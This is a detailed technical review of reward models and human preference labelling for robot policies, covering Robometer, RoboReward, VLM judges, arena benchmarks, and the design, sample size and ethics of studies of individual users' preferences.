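A policy trained with Robometer gets its reward from the progress estimate, not the preference output. The comparisons affect that reward indirectly, by changing the parts of the network that all three outputs share. In the Bradley-Terry model, each comparison directly changes the two scores.

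### What the million trajectories contain

Robometer's data still required human work. People operated the robots in the demonstrations, and the researchers spent about two minutes per source looking at ten trajectories to find when the task was actually finished.

Human evaluators also scored the 12,379 entries from RoboArena, recording both how much progress each attempt made and which attempts they preferred. Liang and colleagues build their comparisons from the progress scores, so if an evaluator preferred the less complete attempt because it was gentler, Robometer learns the opposite preference.

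The total also overstates the variety because it counts every pairing of a video with a description, sometimes with several camera views of one attempt. One source's 34,098 long recordings became 216,911 entries because the dataset also describes each step separately. About 140,000 entries, or 13%, come from datasets that mix good and bad attempts, and nearly three-quarters of those are simulated.

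Recorded outcomes are not always correct either. In one of the mixed datasets, a VLM had labeled each attempt as a success or failure. Liang and colleagues found these labels so noisy that they used a second VLM to filter them, which removed 45% of the trajectories.

### How well the comparisons work

Liang and colleagues collected a test set of 976 trajectories at three universities, in scenes that none of the reward models had trained on. They used two main measures:

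- Progress correlation is the correlation between a model's score and the time elapsed in a successful video. A perfect result is 1, but a clock would also get 1.
- The ranking score (Kendall's τ) compares the final scores of failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so with no ties a score of 0.64 means that 82% are right.

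The paper reports an average gain of 14% in correlation over the best earlier models, and a 32% relative gain in telling successful attempts from weaker ones. The 14% appears to be the average of a 20% gain on familiar datasets and a 7.5% gain on the new scenes, both over the smaller of two rival RoboReward models. The 32% matches the ranking scores in the paper's text, which are 0.66 for Robometer and 0.50 for the same rival. Its tables give Robometer 0.64, which would make the gain 28%.

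The next table separates the effect of the comparisons from that of the extra data. LIBERO is the set of simulated household tasks that Li and colleagues also used.

| Training | Correlation, new scenes | Ranking, new scenes | Ranking, new LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Preference loss added | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Failed attempts added too | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

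In the LIBERO test, the first two models trained on the same 1,709 successful demonstrations, so the rise from 0.63 to 0.74 comes from the preference loss. Adding 1,929 failed attempts raised the score further. On the new scenes, the ranking score doubled while the correlation barely changed, which suggests that a model can track progress through a successful attempt without being good at recognising a bad one.

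Reversed video was the most useful source of pairs, and producing it takes almost no effort. Without it, the ranking score on the new scenes fell from 0.64 to 0.48, compared with 0.56 without the instruction pairs and 0.59 without the mediocre attempts.

The way the network compares videos mattered even more. When Liang and colleagues replaced their preference output with the Bradley-Terry formula, the ranking score fell to 0.33. They attribute this to the formula scoring each video separately, whereas their network can use both videos together to predict a preference. A team with human labels could try the same design.

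#### Policies trained with Robometer

Liang and colleagues report success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative across three uses: learning by trial and error, learning from stored trajectories, and choosing which demonstrations to imitate. For the first use, they tested two tasks on a real robot arm, running 20 trials of each.

| Task | Before training | With RoboReward | With Robometer |
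|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Put corn in a pot, then the lid on the pot | 20% | 20% | 70% |

Success rates were 1.5 and 3.5 times those with RoboReward, and Liang and colleagues report the average, 2.5. Such ratios are sensitive to low baselines, and RoboReward's lower success rate, 20%, is only four successes in 20. The gains of 30 and 50 percentage points are large and easier to interpret. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, so the policy learned to repeat the mistake.

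### RoboReward and its human check

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, generate ratings instead of comparisons. A rating of 1 means that the robot changed nothing relevant to the task, and 5 means that it met every requirement. Most of their videos show successful demonstrations, which get a 5. To produce lower ratings, they keep the video and change the instruction:

1. GPT-5 mini, a VLM from OpenAI, describes what happens in the video.
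2. It plans new instructions for which the same video would deserve a 1, 2, 3 or 4.
3. A language model writes out each instruction.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the results and rejects any set that isn't consistent.

For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot would get partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" and none for "clean the pot on the stove". Lee and colleagues also cut some successful videos short and converted RoboArena's human progress scores to the same scale. This produced 54,135 examples, including 2,831 in the test set.

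One person checked each test example by watching the video and then accepting or rejecting the proposed rating. That person could see the rating and GPT-5 mini's reasons for it, which may have encouraged them to agree. Lee and colleagues discarded the rejected examples, so the test set leaves out every case where the person disagreed with the proposed rating. The check probably removed obvious errors, but it doesn't measure how often people would independently give the same rating.

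Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, measuring how far their ratings were from the correct ones on average.

| Model | Average error, all data | Average error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Lowest-ranked model | 1.61 | 1.44 |

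If the ratings were evenly spread from 1 to 5, a program that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. Four of the 22 models did worse than that. GPT-5 mini beat the larger GPT-5, perhaps partly because GPT-5 mini was used to help create and filter the labels. RoboArena is a fairer test because its scores came from people. All the general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

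Accuracy also varied widely between datasets. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one and 1.37 on another. A team planning to use such a model would need to test it on its own robot and cameras.

#### A person's reward compared with a model's

Lee and colleagues also trained policies on a real arm with rewards from different sources, then ran 20 trials of each.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
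|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The person judged only whether each attempt had succeeded, which is a question with a clear answer. Even so, replacing the person lowered performance by 25 percentage points on one task and ten on the other, although the ten-point difference is only two trials. Some of Gemini's errors were easy to spot. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it.

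### Asking a model which attempt is better

Robometer can only make a comparison if it has a known outcome, an instruction, or a successful video to play in reverse. RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method by Yufei Wang and colleagues, can label pairs of attempts without recorded outcomes. It shows a general-purpose vision-language model one image from each attempt and asks which better achieves the task's goal. It then trains a reward model for that task on the answers.

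Liang and colleagues tested this method with GPT-5 mini, using the last frame of each video. When the two attempts differed in quality, GPT-5 mini chose the better one 55.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Robometer. When the videos showed different tasks, GPT-5 mini scored 65.1% and Robometer 97.6%. Guessing between the two videos would give 50%, though GPT-5 mini could also answer that it saw no difference. Robometer had the advantage of training on robot videos and seeing eight frames from each.

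#### Pooling several models

PrefCLM, another 2024 method, from Ruiqi Wang and colleagues, combines the judgements of several language models. It uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that lets each source leave some of its belief undecided. Suppose two models judge the same pair:

| | A is better | B is better | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
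| Combined | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

To get the combined figure for A, the rule adds the cases where both models favour A (0.6 × 0.5) to those where one favours A and the other is undecided (0.6 × 0.3 and 0.3 × 0.5), giving 0.63. It then divides that sum by 0.83, the share of cases in which the models don't contradict each other.

Combining the two models' judgments gives higher confidence than either model alone, which is justified only if their errors are independent. *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) warns that VLM judges given the same evidence and scoring rules may make correlated errors. As with votes among people, pooling can't correct a mistake the models share.

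PrefCLM also lets a user give feedback that changes how the models judge, and this was tested with ten people. The feedback brings human preferences back into the process but requires far fewer answers from people than labelling every pair would.

#### How often models agree with people

The clearest recent figure is for judging success rather than preference. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 labeled 100 real clips from RoboArena, half of them successes, and matched the human label on 78 (95% confidence interval about 69% to 85%). That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but roughly one label in five was wrong.

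Agreement on quality seems to be lower. The best model in *TrustRoboReward* had a rank correlation of 0.55 with human ratings. *RoboWorM* (2026) compared VLMs with human raters on computer-generated robot videos and found that the models had significant difficulty assessing physics and whether different camera views matched. A model that misses such details would be bad at judging how gently a robot puts down a glass.

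*R2S-Eval* (2026) uses a VLM to choose between real attempts by overall quality, as a human annotator would. The model first describes each video, then compares the descriptions and must pick a winner. A wobble or hard landing that a description leaves out can't affect the choice.

*ROOT* (2026) comes closest to judging style. It used three VLMs to rate the posture and style of simulated robots that had to move in a requested way, such as creeping like a spider. People separately compared some of the same behaviours. *ROOT* interprets the VLM ratings alongside measurements from the simulator, because a movement can look right even when the feet touch the ground in the wrong pattern.

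A small set of human annotations can also look larger than it is when the videos are compared in pairs. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) tested its own judge and eight others against human annotations of 50 videos. Fifty videos form 1,225 pairs, but one mistaken annotation affects 49 of them, so the pairs aren't independent tests.

Any agreement figure should also be compared with how often people agree with each other. A model that agrees with a careful annotator on 78% of pairs is almost as good as a second annotator if two careful people agree on 80%, but much worse if they agree on 95%. When people want different things, even a perfect model can't agree with all of them.

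### What completion leaves out

Generated comparisons can replace much of the human labour in teaching a robot what counts as finishing a task, but they can't be used to decide whose idea of "careful" or "polite" the robot should follow. This limit follows from how Robometer makes its comparison pairs.

Robometer pairs attempts at the same instruction only if their outcome or progress differs. If one expert closes a cupboard door gently and another slams it, Robometer never compares the two demonstrations, because both end with a progress label of 1. The progress labels also don't reflect speed, because the label halfway through a successful video is 0.5, whether the video lasts ten seconds or a minute.

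In the toast example, a progress model would favour the attempt that reached the plate over the one that used the spatula but dropped the toast. Someone who cares most about hygiene would have no way to object. Liang and colleagues also note that Robometer can't sense contact forces, so it may miss problems these forces cause until the effects are visible.

A style can become part of the task if the instruction mentions it. One small dataset in Robometer's collection includes instructions such as "stir 3 times", and a robot that stirred twice would not have finished. Demonstrations with the instruction "close the door gently" could similarly make gentleness part of the task. But somebody would still have to decide which demonstrations were gentle, and a single set of labels would apply the same standard of gentleness to every user.

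### Adding style to a progress model

A progress model could still save human work if it handles completion and a small set of human labels adds the style. One simple version adds two scores:

r(A) = w × progress(A) + style(A, user)

where w controls how much completion counts. *Residual Reward Models* uses a similar sum of an existing reward and a part learned from preferences. If two attempts both finish the task, the progress terms cancel and the user's choice depends only on style.

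The progress weight w matters when only one attempt finishes. Suppose attempt A slams the door shut, while B moves it gently but stops when 60% of the task is complete. With w at 5, A scores 2 points more than B for progress and 1.5 less for style, so A wins. With w at 3, A's lead on progress falls to 1.2 points, so B wins, and the policy could learn to move doors gently without closing them.

Liang and colleagues tested part of this idea. They trained Robometer further on about 11,000 trajectories of robot failures and corrections from 16 tasks, and its ranking score on that data rose from 0.44 to 0.80. The general VLM that Robometer started from reached only 0.10 after the same training. Learning about progress first helped the model recognise failures in a new dataset.

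That result doesn't show that it would help with style. The extra data was about failures, and 11,000 trajectories is far more than the 200 per task in the worked budget. Progress training might even make style harder to learn, because it rewards the network for giving gentle and rough successes the same score. A separate output for style would help only if the network still represents that difference.

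A safer way to use a progress model is to select which pairs people compare. If half of a task's 200 rollouts succeed, only about a quarter of all possible pairs contain two successes, so 300 random comparisons would include about 75 such pairs. By using the model to find the successes, a team could use all 300 comparisons on pairs of successful rollouts, where people's answers reveal most about style. The 100 successes would provide 4,950 such pairs. People could also check a sample of the rollouts that the model rejected, because some may have succeeded in a way it failed to detect.

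## Designing and testing a study across users and tasks

Even with clear questions, careful annotators and well-chosen pairs, a dataset's main result can have several explanations. Suppose one group of people labels kitchen tasks, another labels laundry, and the kitchen group more often prefers the slower attempt. The kitchen group may be more cautious in general, kitchen tasks may call for more care, or this group may be cautious only around food. Collecting more labels in the same way can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers have to decide in advance who labels which tasks.

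### Separating people from tasks

Take pairs in which one attempt is gentler and the other is faster. A simple model of people's answers is

log-odds that user u picks the gentler attempt on task t = m + a_u + b_t + c_ut

The sigmoid turns log-odds into probabilities, so log-odds of 0 mean 50% and log-odds of 2 mean 88%. Here m is the average lean towards gentleness, a_u is how much further this user leans that way on every task, and b_t is how much further everyone does on this task. The term c_ut covers anything specific to this user on this task.

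The invented percentages below show how often two people pick the gentler attempt.

| | Placing a glass | Closing a door |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 88% | 50% |
| Ben | 50% | 12% |

Ana's log-odds are 2 higher than Ben's on both tasks, and the glass is 2 higher than the door for both people, so the person and task terms explain all four numbers. If Ben picked the gentler door attempt 88% of the time because a baby sleeps in the next room, the model would also need the combined term. But if researchers asked Ana only about glasses and Ben only about doors, they would see 88% and 12% and couldn't tell whether the person or the task term explained the difference.

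The cleanest solution is a fully crossed design, in which every user labels every task. Zhang and colleagues used this design with ten people and 1,800 scenes. In *PAWS* (2026), which presents a method for learning from preferences over short segments, ten people labeled 50 comparisons on each of two simulated tasks. A fully crossed study of 100 tasks, with 50 comparisons per task, would take each user 56 hours.

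In a partly crossed design, each user gets a sample of the tasks, and the samples overlap enough to link users through shared tasks. The next table shows how to divide 500 comparisons per user in a study with 100 users and 100 tasks.

| Part | Comparisons per user | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core: the same five comparisons on each of ten tasks | 50 | To compare people on identical pairs |
| Repeats of core comparisons | 30 | To measure label noise |
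| Eight more tasks, drawn at random from 70 | 336 | To train the model and test it on familiar tasks |
| Two more tasks, drawn at random from 20 held-out tasks | 84 | To test the model on new tasks |

This takes each user about five and a half hours and costs about $8,300 in total, the same as the cheaper version of the worked budget. Sixty users provide training labels and 40 are held out. Ten people label each of the 20 held-out tasks, and about 11 label each of the other 70.

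The repeats come from the core so that the same pairs show how often people contradict themselves and how often they disagree with each other. Software should also randomise the order of the tasks and which attempt appears on the left. If one task always came last, everyone would answer it when they were most tired.

With 42 labels for one user on one task, the share of gentle choices has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is too imprecise to conclude much about Ben and his door. But the study contains 1,000 such combinations of user and task, enough to estimate how large the effects specific to each combination usually are. If they are small, a robot can learn a person's preferences on a few tasks and apply them to the rest; otherwise, it will have to keep asking that person about new tasks.

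### Four tests on held-out data

The design allows four tests, depending on whether the model has already trained on labels from the user, the task, both or neither.

| Users and tasks | Test labels | What a good result shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar users, familiar tasks | About 2,000 | The model has learned these people's preferences on these tasks | Whether it works anywhere else |
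| New users, familiar tasks | 13,440 | A few answers are enough to fit the model to a new person | Whether it works on other tasks, or for kinds of people missing from the sample |
| Familiar users, new tasks | 5,040 | Something the model learned carries over to other tasks | Whether that is personal taste or only what everyone wants |
| New users, new tasks | 3,360 | The model can predict a new person's choices on a task without training labels | The cause, if the result is poor |

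The model needs some information about each new user. It can use the user's 50 core answers, which all concern familiar tasks. Researchers should report accuracy with none, ten and all 50 of those answers, because a home user may have patience for only ten.

The test on familiar users and tasks is easy to get wrong because a model can do well by memorizing a score for each rollout. If the training labels rank rollout A above B and B above C, those scores are enough to predict that A beats C. Researchers can prevent this by building the test pairs only from rollouts kept out of training, for example 60 of the 200 for each task.

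Choosing held-out tasks requires similar care. Training on "open the drawer" and holding out "close the drawer," as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, only tests generalization to a closely related task. To support claims of broader generalization, a study should hold out whole families of tasks, such as everything involving doors.

#### What to compare the accuracy with

Suppose everybody agrees on 80% of the pairs, perhaps because the robot dropped the object in one attempt, and people split evenly on the other 20%. A pooled model that makes the same prediction for everyone would still be right on 90% of labels. A perfect model of every individual would be right on 100%, so personalisation can add at most ten percentage points. If 10% of labels are mistakes, the perfect model matches only 90% of labels and the pooled model 82%, which reduces the gap to eight points. Researchers should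 therefore report accuracy separately for the pairs on which people disagree.

A second check is to deliberately give the model another user's core answers. If it predicts Ana's choices as well from Ben's answers as from her own, it hasn't learned anything specific to Ana from her answers.

Researchers also have to choose their settings before they look at the test answers. Zhang and colleagues tested whether vision-language models predict a person's choices better when given a profile of that person, based on a 78-item questionnaire on traits such as personality, empathy and trust in robots. One model's score rose from 64.1 to 73.9 out of 100, but the higher score uses whichever parts of the profile worked best for each combination of person and model. Picking the best of several attempts raises a score even when the profile carries no information, so some of the gain may be luck. Choosing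 the parts on some people and testing them on others would show how much of the gain comes from the profile.

### How many people and labels

The number of labels depends on how small a preference the study needs to detect. Suppose 60% of answers favour one kind of behaviour, and researchers want to distinguish this from an even split. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. If all the labels are independent, they need

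n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

Labels from one person aren't independent, because someone who likes gentle robots will say so again and again. With k labels per person, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1) × r

where r is the correlation between two labels from the same person. A correlation of 0.1 sounds small. It means that individuals' rates of choosing the gentler attempt have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points around the average of 60%.

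| Labels per person | Multiplier | Labels needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 194 | 194 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 369 | 37 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 1,145 | 23 |
| 500 | 50.9 | 9,875 | 20 |

Reducing the labels per person from 50 to 10 cuts the total number of labels by two-thirds but requires 14 more people. Collecting more labels per person soon stops helping, because with this correlation the study needs at least 20 people, however many labels each one provides.

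The cheapest split depends on what it costs to recruit and train somebody:

best k ≈ √((cost per person / cost per label) × (1 − r) / r)

With ten minutes of paid training ($2.50) per person and 17-cent labels, the best number is about 12 labels per person. If each person costs $30 instead of $2.50, perhaps because they have to travel to a laboratory, the best number rises to about 40.

These numbers work for estimating the average but provide much less information about any one person. With ten labels per user, the standard error of an individual's rate is about 15 points, as large as the real differences between people, while 50 labels reduce it to about 7. A study of individual preferences should therefore collect far more labels from each user than the cheapest split provides, as the 500-comparison design does.

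Tasks cause the same problem as people. If some tasks favour gentleness more than others, labels from the same task are also correlated. A rough formula for the number of independent labels that a crossed study is worth is

effective labels = 1 / (r_user / U + r_task / T + (1 − r_user − r_task) / N)

for U users, T tasks and N labels. If both correlations are 0.1, a study with ten tasks is never worth more than 100 independent labels, even with a million people. With 50 users and 50 tasks, 700 labels are enough to reach the target of 194.

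The 20 held-out tasks in the example can therefore support a claim about those tasks, but only a weak one about household tasks in general. A team that wants to make the general claim could hold out 50 of the 100 tasks, but its training set would be less varied.

### Three projects that compare robots at scale

No published study has used this design with robots at anything like this scale. The largest sets of human comparisons come from projects that aim instead to rank existing policies.

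#### RoboArena

Laboratories find it hard to reproduce one another's test scenes, so Atreya and colleagues built RoboArena to let evaluators choose their own tasks and scenes. In each session, a central server picks two of the seven policies at random and gives the evaluator only the network addresses of the computers that run them. The evaluator has to match the starting conditions for both policies but can change them between comparisons.

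To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task. This brought the total to 4,284 rollouts, seven for each of the 612 comparisons. The average progress scores gave a reference ranking. The ranking from comparisons agreed with this reference better than a conventional evaluation with 17 standard tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

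The check somewhat favours RoboArena because the reference ranking uses the same tasks and evaluators as RoboArena's comparisons, and two-sevenths of the reference rollouts come from those comparisons. The conventional evaluation had none of these advantages. The result still supports spreading a fixed number of trials over many scenes.

#### RobotArena ∞

Jangir and colleagues tested six VLAs in simulation, without physical robots. Their software turned videos of real robots into simulated scenes, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs, compared videos of the results. The benchmark has about 100 basic scenes, but the 8,749 human comparisons cover 70 of them.

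Workers first had to judge at least eight of ten easy pairs correctly, which someone guessing left or right would do about 5% of the time. Before each choice, they also had to describe what each robot did. Jangir and colleagues found that requiring written explanations made the answers more accurate.

The human ranking of the six policies matched the ranking from a VLM's progress scores. Two random orders of six would match once in 720 times, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But it shows agreement about averages, which is much easier to reach than agreement about individual pairs. The VLM also received the simulator's record of where every object was, which a robot in a real kitchen wouldn't have. In another set of scenes, the VLM gave one policy a high score because the target happened to be in the way when the robot lowered its arm onto the workbench.

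#### RoboColosseum

The newest project, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ran live trials on a larger scale. The team collected 5,699 comparisons in 41 days at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. They hired up to 30 full-time operators, because projects that depend on students and volunteers are hard to keep going. They compared five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra.

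Nguyen and colleagues tested their rankings by repeatedly dividing the sites into two halves and ranking the policies from each half separately. On two types of robot, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 85% of policy pairs. On the third, a low-cost arm called the SO-101, they agreed on 59%, compared with 50% expected by chance. A large total number of comparisons therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking for each type of robot.

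Dividing the data by site is a good model for a user study, which should be split into halves with no users in common. In another, less demanding analysis, rankings from random subsets of 4,755 comparisons agreed with the full ranking on 95% of policy pairs. But each subset contained 83% of the data behind the full ranking, so the two rankings were bound to be similar.

Choosing the most informative policy pairs also saved trials. Active selection needed 400 to 500 comparisons to reach about 90% agreement with the full ranking, while uniform sampling needed roughly 1,000. This saving is larger than active selection often achieves for reward models, probably because ranking eight policies requires only eight scores.

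### Why a ranking of policies isn't a model of users

| | RoboArena | RobotArena ∞ | RoboColosseum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 612 | 8,749 | 5,699 |
| Policies or AI models | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Setting | Real arms at seven institutions | 70 simulated scenes | Real robots at 124 sites |
| Judges | Mostly researchers | Crowd workers | Hired operators |
| What they saw | Live robot | Video | Live robot |

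All three projects estimate which policy does best for judges in general. Their ranking formulas give each policy a score, and two also account for task difficulty, but none has a term for the individual judge.

RoboColosseum's main ranking doesn't use preferences at all. It uses only whether each attempt succeeded:

P(policy p succeeds on task t) = sigmoid(ability of p − difficulty of t)

This is sensible for measuring competence, since two failures on a very hard task give little evidence of which policy is better. But it doesn't use an operator's view that one of two successful attempts was too rough.

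Each RoboColosseum comparison also has its own task, as in the kitchen and laundry example, so it would be hard to tell from the data whether an operator dislikes jerky movement or jerkiness matters for the task. RobotArena ∞ is closer to a crossed design. If the comparisons were spread evenly over its 70 scenes and 15 possible pairs of policies, each combination got about eight answers. With a record of who gave each answer, researchers could start to look for groups of workers who consistently disagree.

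Projects like these could add a shared core of recorded pairs that every operator judges. With 30 operators and 50 pairs, the 1,500 labels would take about 17 hours and cost only $250 at the worked budget's rates.

### Whether these records could train reward models

RoboArena's data is in the right format for training a reward model. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, describes policy ranking and preference learning as using the same pairwise question. Along with each comparison, RoboArena stores the instruction, the robot's observations and actions, and the evaluator's explanation, which is everything needed to train a reward model.

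RoboArena's contents are less suited to training a reward model. It has one preference label per task, while Torne and colleagues collected hundreds, so a reward model would have to share nearly everything it learned across tasks. The progress scores provide more training data, since seven rollouts of a task form 21 pairs, or 12,852 across the study before removing ties. But a model would mostly learn about task completion from those pairs, as it would from Liang and colleagues' training data.

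Labels that reflect more than task completion are rarer. In 11% of RoboArena's comparisons, or about 67, the evaluator's preference didn't match the progress scores. Often the two policies had equal scores but the evaluator still preferred one. In one such pair, both policies finished the task, and the evaluator preferred the one that did it on the first try. In another, one arm went back to its starting pose after putting down a cup, while the other kept grabbing at it. A reward model for style would need judgements like these, but 67 from a small group of researchers is too little data to train one well.

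RoboColosseum has more comparisons but few successful attempts. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six task categories. If two attempts succeeded independently at that rate, fewer than 2% of pairs would contain two successes. The real share is probably higher because successes cluster on easy tasks, but most pairs still contain at least one failure.

Failures are also useful for testing reward models. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) used RoboArena's human scores to test three general-purpose reward models. The models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. In a separate test, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three models still gave it high rewards.

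Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of recorded failures, since most robot datasets keep only successful demonstrations. When they gave one of the models videos of real failures as examples, its rankings agreed better with people's. Arena records could therefore help train and test reward models on recognizing bad attempts. A project would still need to collect its own labels for individual users' preferences.

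### Who takes part

The people in these studies are a narrow sample of those who might live with a robot. Atreya and colleagues credit 17 of the paper's authors with evaluating policies and thank five other people for helping. Robotics researchers know what is hard for a robot, so they may forgive a clumsy grasp that would annoy other people. They may also notice faults that others would miss.

Crowd workers are somewhat closer to the general public, and Jangir and colleagues describe theirs as everyday end users, the people robots should ultimately serve. But crowd workers who are paid to watch videos of a simulated arm don't have to live with the robot. Yuan and colleagues' crowd workers were also all between 18 and 45, which excludes most people whose age might make them want a robot's help.

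Disability can change which behaviour is better. A wheelchair user may want a cup left near the table's edge, where somebody else would worry about it falling. A deaf user may not mind a noisy arm but may want it to stay in view. Culture might also affect how close a robot should come to a guest or which foods it may store together. These are only plausible examples, because none of the large comparison projects reports results by age, disability or culture.

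Random recruitment often yields too few people from small groups. If a group makes up 5% of users, a random sample of 20 people will miss it 36% of the time. A sample of 100 will usually include about five members, well below the 20 or so needed to detect even a 60% preference. Researchers who care about a particular group should recruit at least 20 to 40 of its members, then give them less weight when averaging over the whole population.

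Zhang and colleagues' questionnaire covers age, gender, living situation and experience with robots, and a larger study could use a similar one. With only ten people, though, nobody can tell whether a difference comes from age, personality or something else about the person.

Collecting such details also changes the researchers' obligations. The ten labellers in *PAWS* took part anonymously, and the researchers' institution didn't require ethics approval. A study that links each answer to a person's age or disability would hold sensitive personal data, so it would need informed consent and probably an ethics review. Researchers can give each participant a code number and store names separately, but they can't drop the link between a person and their labels without defeating the purpose of the study.

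### Watching a video and being in the room

At the rates in the example budget, a live comparison costs over 20 times as much as a label on existing video, so most labels will have to come from video.

Video is probably good enough for judging whether the toast reached the plate or whether the arm hesitated. It is worse at conveying how loud a motor is, how hard a gripper presses, or how it feels when a metal arm swings past. Someone might prefer the faster attempt on video but the slower one when sitting beside the robot. Video also excludes most blind users, who could judge a live robot by sound, touch and the result.

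Users can't replay a live attempt, and the first attempt they see may influence how they judge the second. Randomising the order stops this from favouring one policy. Hiding which policy is running, as RoboArena does, keeps users and operators from favouring the one they expect to be better.

None of the three arena projects compared live and video judgements of the same attempts, but a study could do so cheaply. Researchers would film the live comparisons and show each user the recordings two weeks later. Suppose the live and video answers match 70% of the time, while two viewings of the same video match 82% of the time. If people make as many mistakes live as on video, the earlier formula for disagreement gives

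(0.82 − 0.70) / (2 × 0.82 − 1) ≈ 19%

So being in the room would have changed people's considered answers on about a fifth of the pairs. Researchers could then see which kinds of pairs these were and use live trials for them and video for the rest.

### Testing the robot that people would get

Tien and colleagues' experiments showed that even an accurate reward model can lead to a robot that behaves badly. Accuracy is still useful for rejecting weak reward models before testing a policy. Lee and colleagues found that reward models with better accuracy on stored videos generally produced better policies, in simulation and on real robots.

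In the final test, users should compare finished policies. In the example, each of the 40 held-out users could compare a policy fitted to their core answers with a pooled policy, once on each of ten held-out tasks. The 400 comparisons would need 800 rollouts, which would take 40 hours and cost $1,600. The users' time would cost another $600. With a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same person, the comparisons would provide about as much information as 210 independent labels, just above the 194 needed to detect a 60% preference for the fitted policy on these tasks.

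Users might prefer the fitted policy because it completes more tasks, not because the robot has learned each person's taste. To check, researchers can record task success separately from preference and have users compare their own policy with one fitted to someone else. If Ana likes Ben's policy as much as her own, personalisation isn't the reason for the improvement. Researchers should also report results for the worst-off users.

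The study needs tasks that the robot can usually complete. In RoboColosseum, systems completed 30.7% of attempts at the easiest tasks and 0.4% at the hardest. With success rates this low, users would mostly compare failures and have little chance to express preferences about style.

The test also has to use the final version of each policy. Nguyen and colleagues ranked five VLAs before and after further training on demonstrations of specific tasks. On the three robots with both rankings, only four, three and six of the ten policy pairs stayed in the same order. The two rankings also used different tasks and measures, so the extra training may not explain all of the change. Even so, users who preferred one policy in a pilot may no longer prefer it after an update.

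Ten comparisons in an afternoon measure users' first impressions. A person who finds slow movement reassuring on the first day may find it irritating by the second week. If the robot is safe enough to leave in people's homes, researchers could repeat the comparisons after two weeks of use and ask users what has started to bother them.
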